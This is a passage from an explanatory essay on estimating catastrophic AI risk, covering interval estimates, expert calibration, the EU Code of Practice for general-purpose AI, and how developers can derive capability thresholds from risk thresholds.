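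Such a range can be enough for a decision. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, its expected cost is between $10 million and $1 billion a year. Wherever the true figure lies in that range, a safeguard that prevents the disaster is worth buying at $5 million a year but not at $2 billion. At $100 million, it may or may not be worth buying, and the people in charge must decide how cautious to be. These calculations count only average losses, so someone who especially wants to avoid catastrophes would pay more.

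Murray and colleagues considered using methods of this kind in their own models. They accept that the methods represent ignorance clearly, but they chose ordinary probability distributions, partly because calculations with ranges can be very demanding.

The sceptic's argument also applies to ranges. A forecaster's ranges are reliable if they contain the true value as often as the forecaster claims, and checking this takes many cases. In the ransomware study, experts should have given wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, since they had more reason to doubt themselves. Some did, but others hardly adjusted. The correlation between an estimate's distance from the average and the width of its range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine experts, with an average of 0.38. A forecaster can always widen a range until it is almost certain to contain the true value,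 but a range from 1 in a billion to 1 in 2 is too wide to be useful.

### How decision-makers manage without a reliable frequency

Regulators and developers can't wait for better estimates, so they have adopted rules that rely less on them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. It names four risks that they must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign the code agree to estimate the probability and severity of each. They may give a range of percentages and euros or use a label such as "moderate", so they can comply without giving a frequency.

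Under the code, developers should also decide in advance which levels of risk they will accept, and define these levels by what their models can do. Most developers already used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they must add safeguards or stop. A risk threshold would instead limit the probability of a harm of a given severity. American aviation rules, for example, require that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

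*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that developers set risk thresholds, use them to choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Risk thresholds are better in principle, because people care about harm and not about test scores, but developers can measure a model's abilities much more reliably than they can estimate the risk. If risk estimates improve, developers can start to use them more directly.

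Suppose a government will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a certain attack succeeds. Experts think about 20 groups a year will attempt it, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The risk without AI is therefore about 1 in 5,000 a year, so AI could make each attempt up to five times as likely to succeed before the risk reached the limit. The developer would look for test tasks that only a model capable of giving that much help could solve, and use success on those tasks as its capability threshold. It could then decide about each new model from test results, without estimating the risk again.

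The experts' estimates are still uncertain. If there are 200 groups rather than 20, the risk is already 1 in 500 without any help from AI, and the threshold is in the wrong place. But this approach lets people argue about the estimate of 20 groups once, in public, before a developer has a finished model it wants to sell.

SaferAI's researchers object to relying on capability thresholds alone. A developer that never estimates the risk can't tell how much a safeguard reduces it or whether the safeguard is sufficient. Separate thresholds can also miss dangers from a combination of abilities that each look acceptable alone. Murray and colleagues propose that developers divide an overall risk limit among the modelled scenarios, calculate how effective safeguards must be to keep each scenario within its share, and then measure whether the safeguards are that effective.

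By 2026 more estimates were available for this purpose, but they disagreed too much to replace capability thresholds. Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable, and five of their 24 risks exceed that level even with practical safeguards. A regulator who trusted the forecasting tournaments would start from a much lower figure but might still want strict rules, since a 0.01% chance of 800 million deaths amounts to 80,000 expected deaths.
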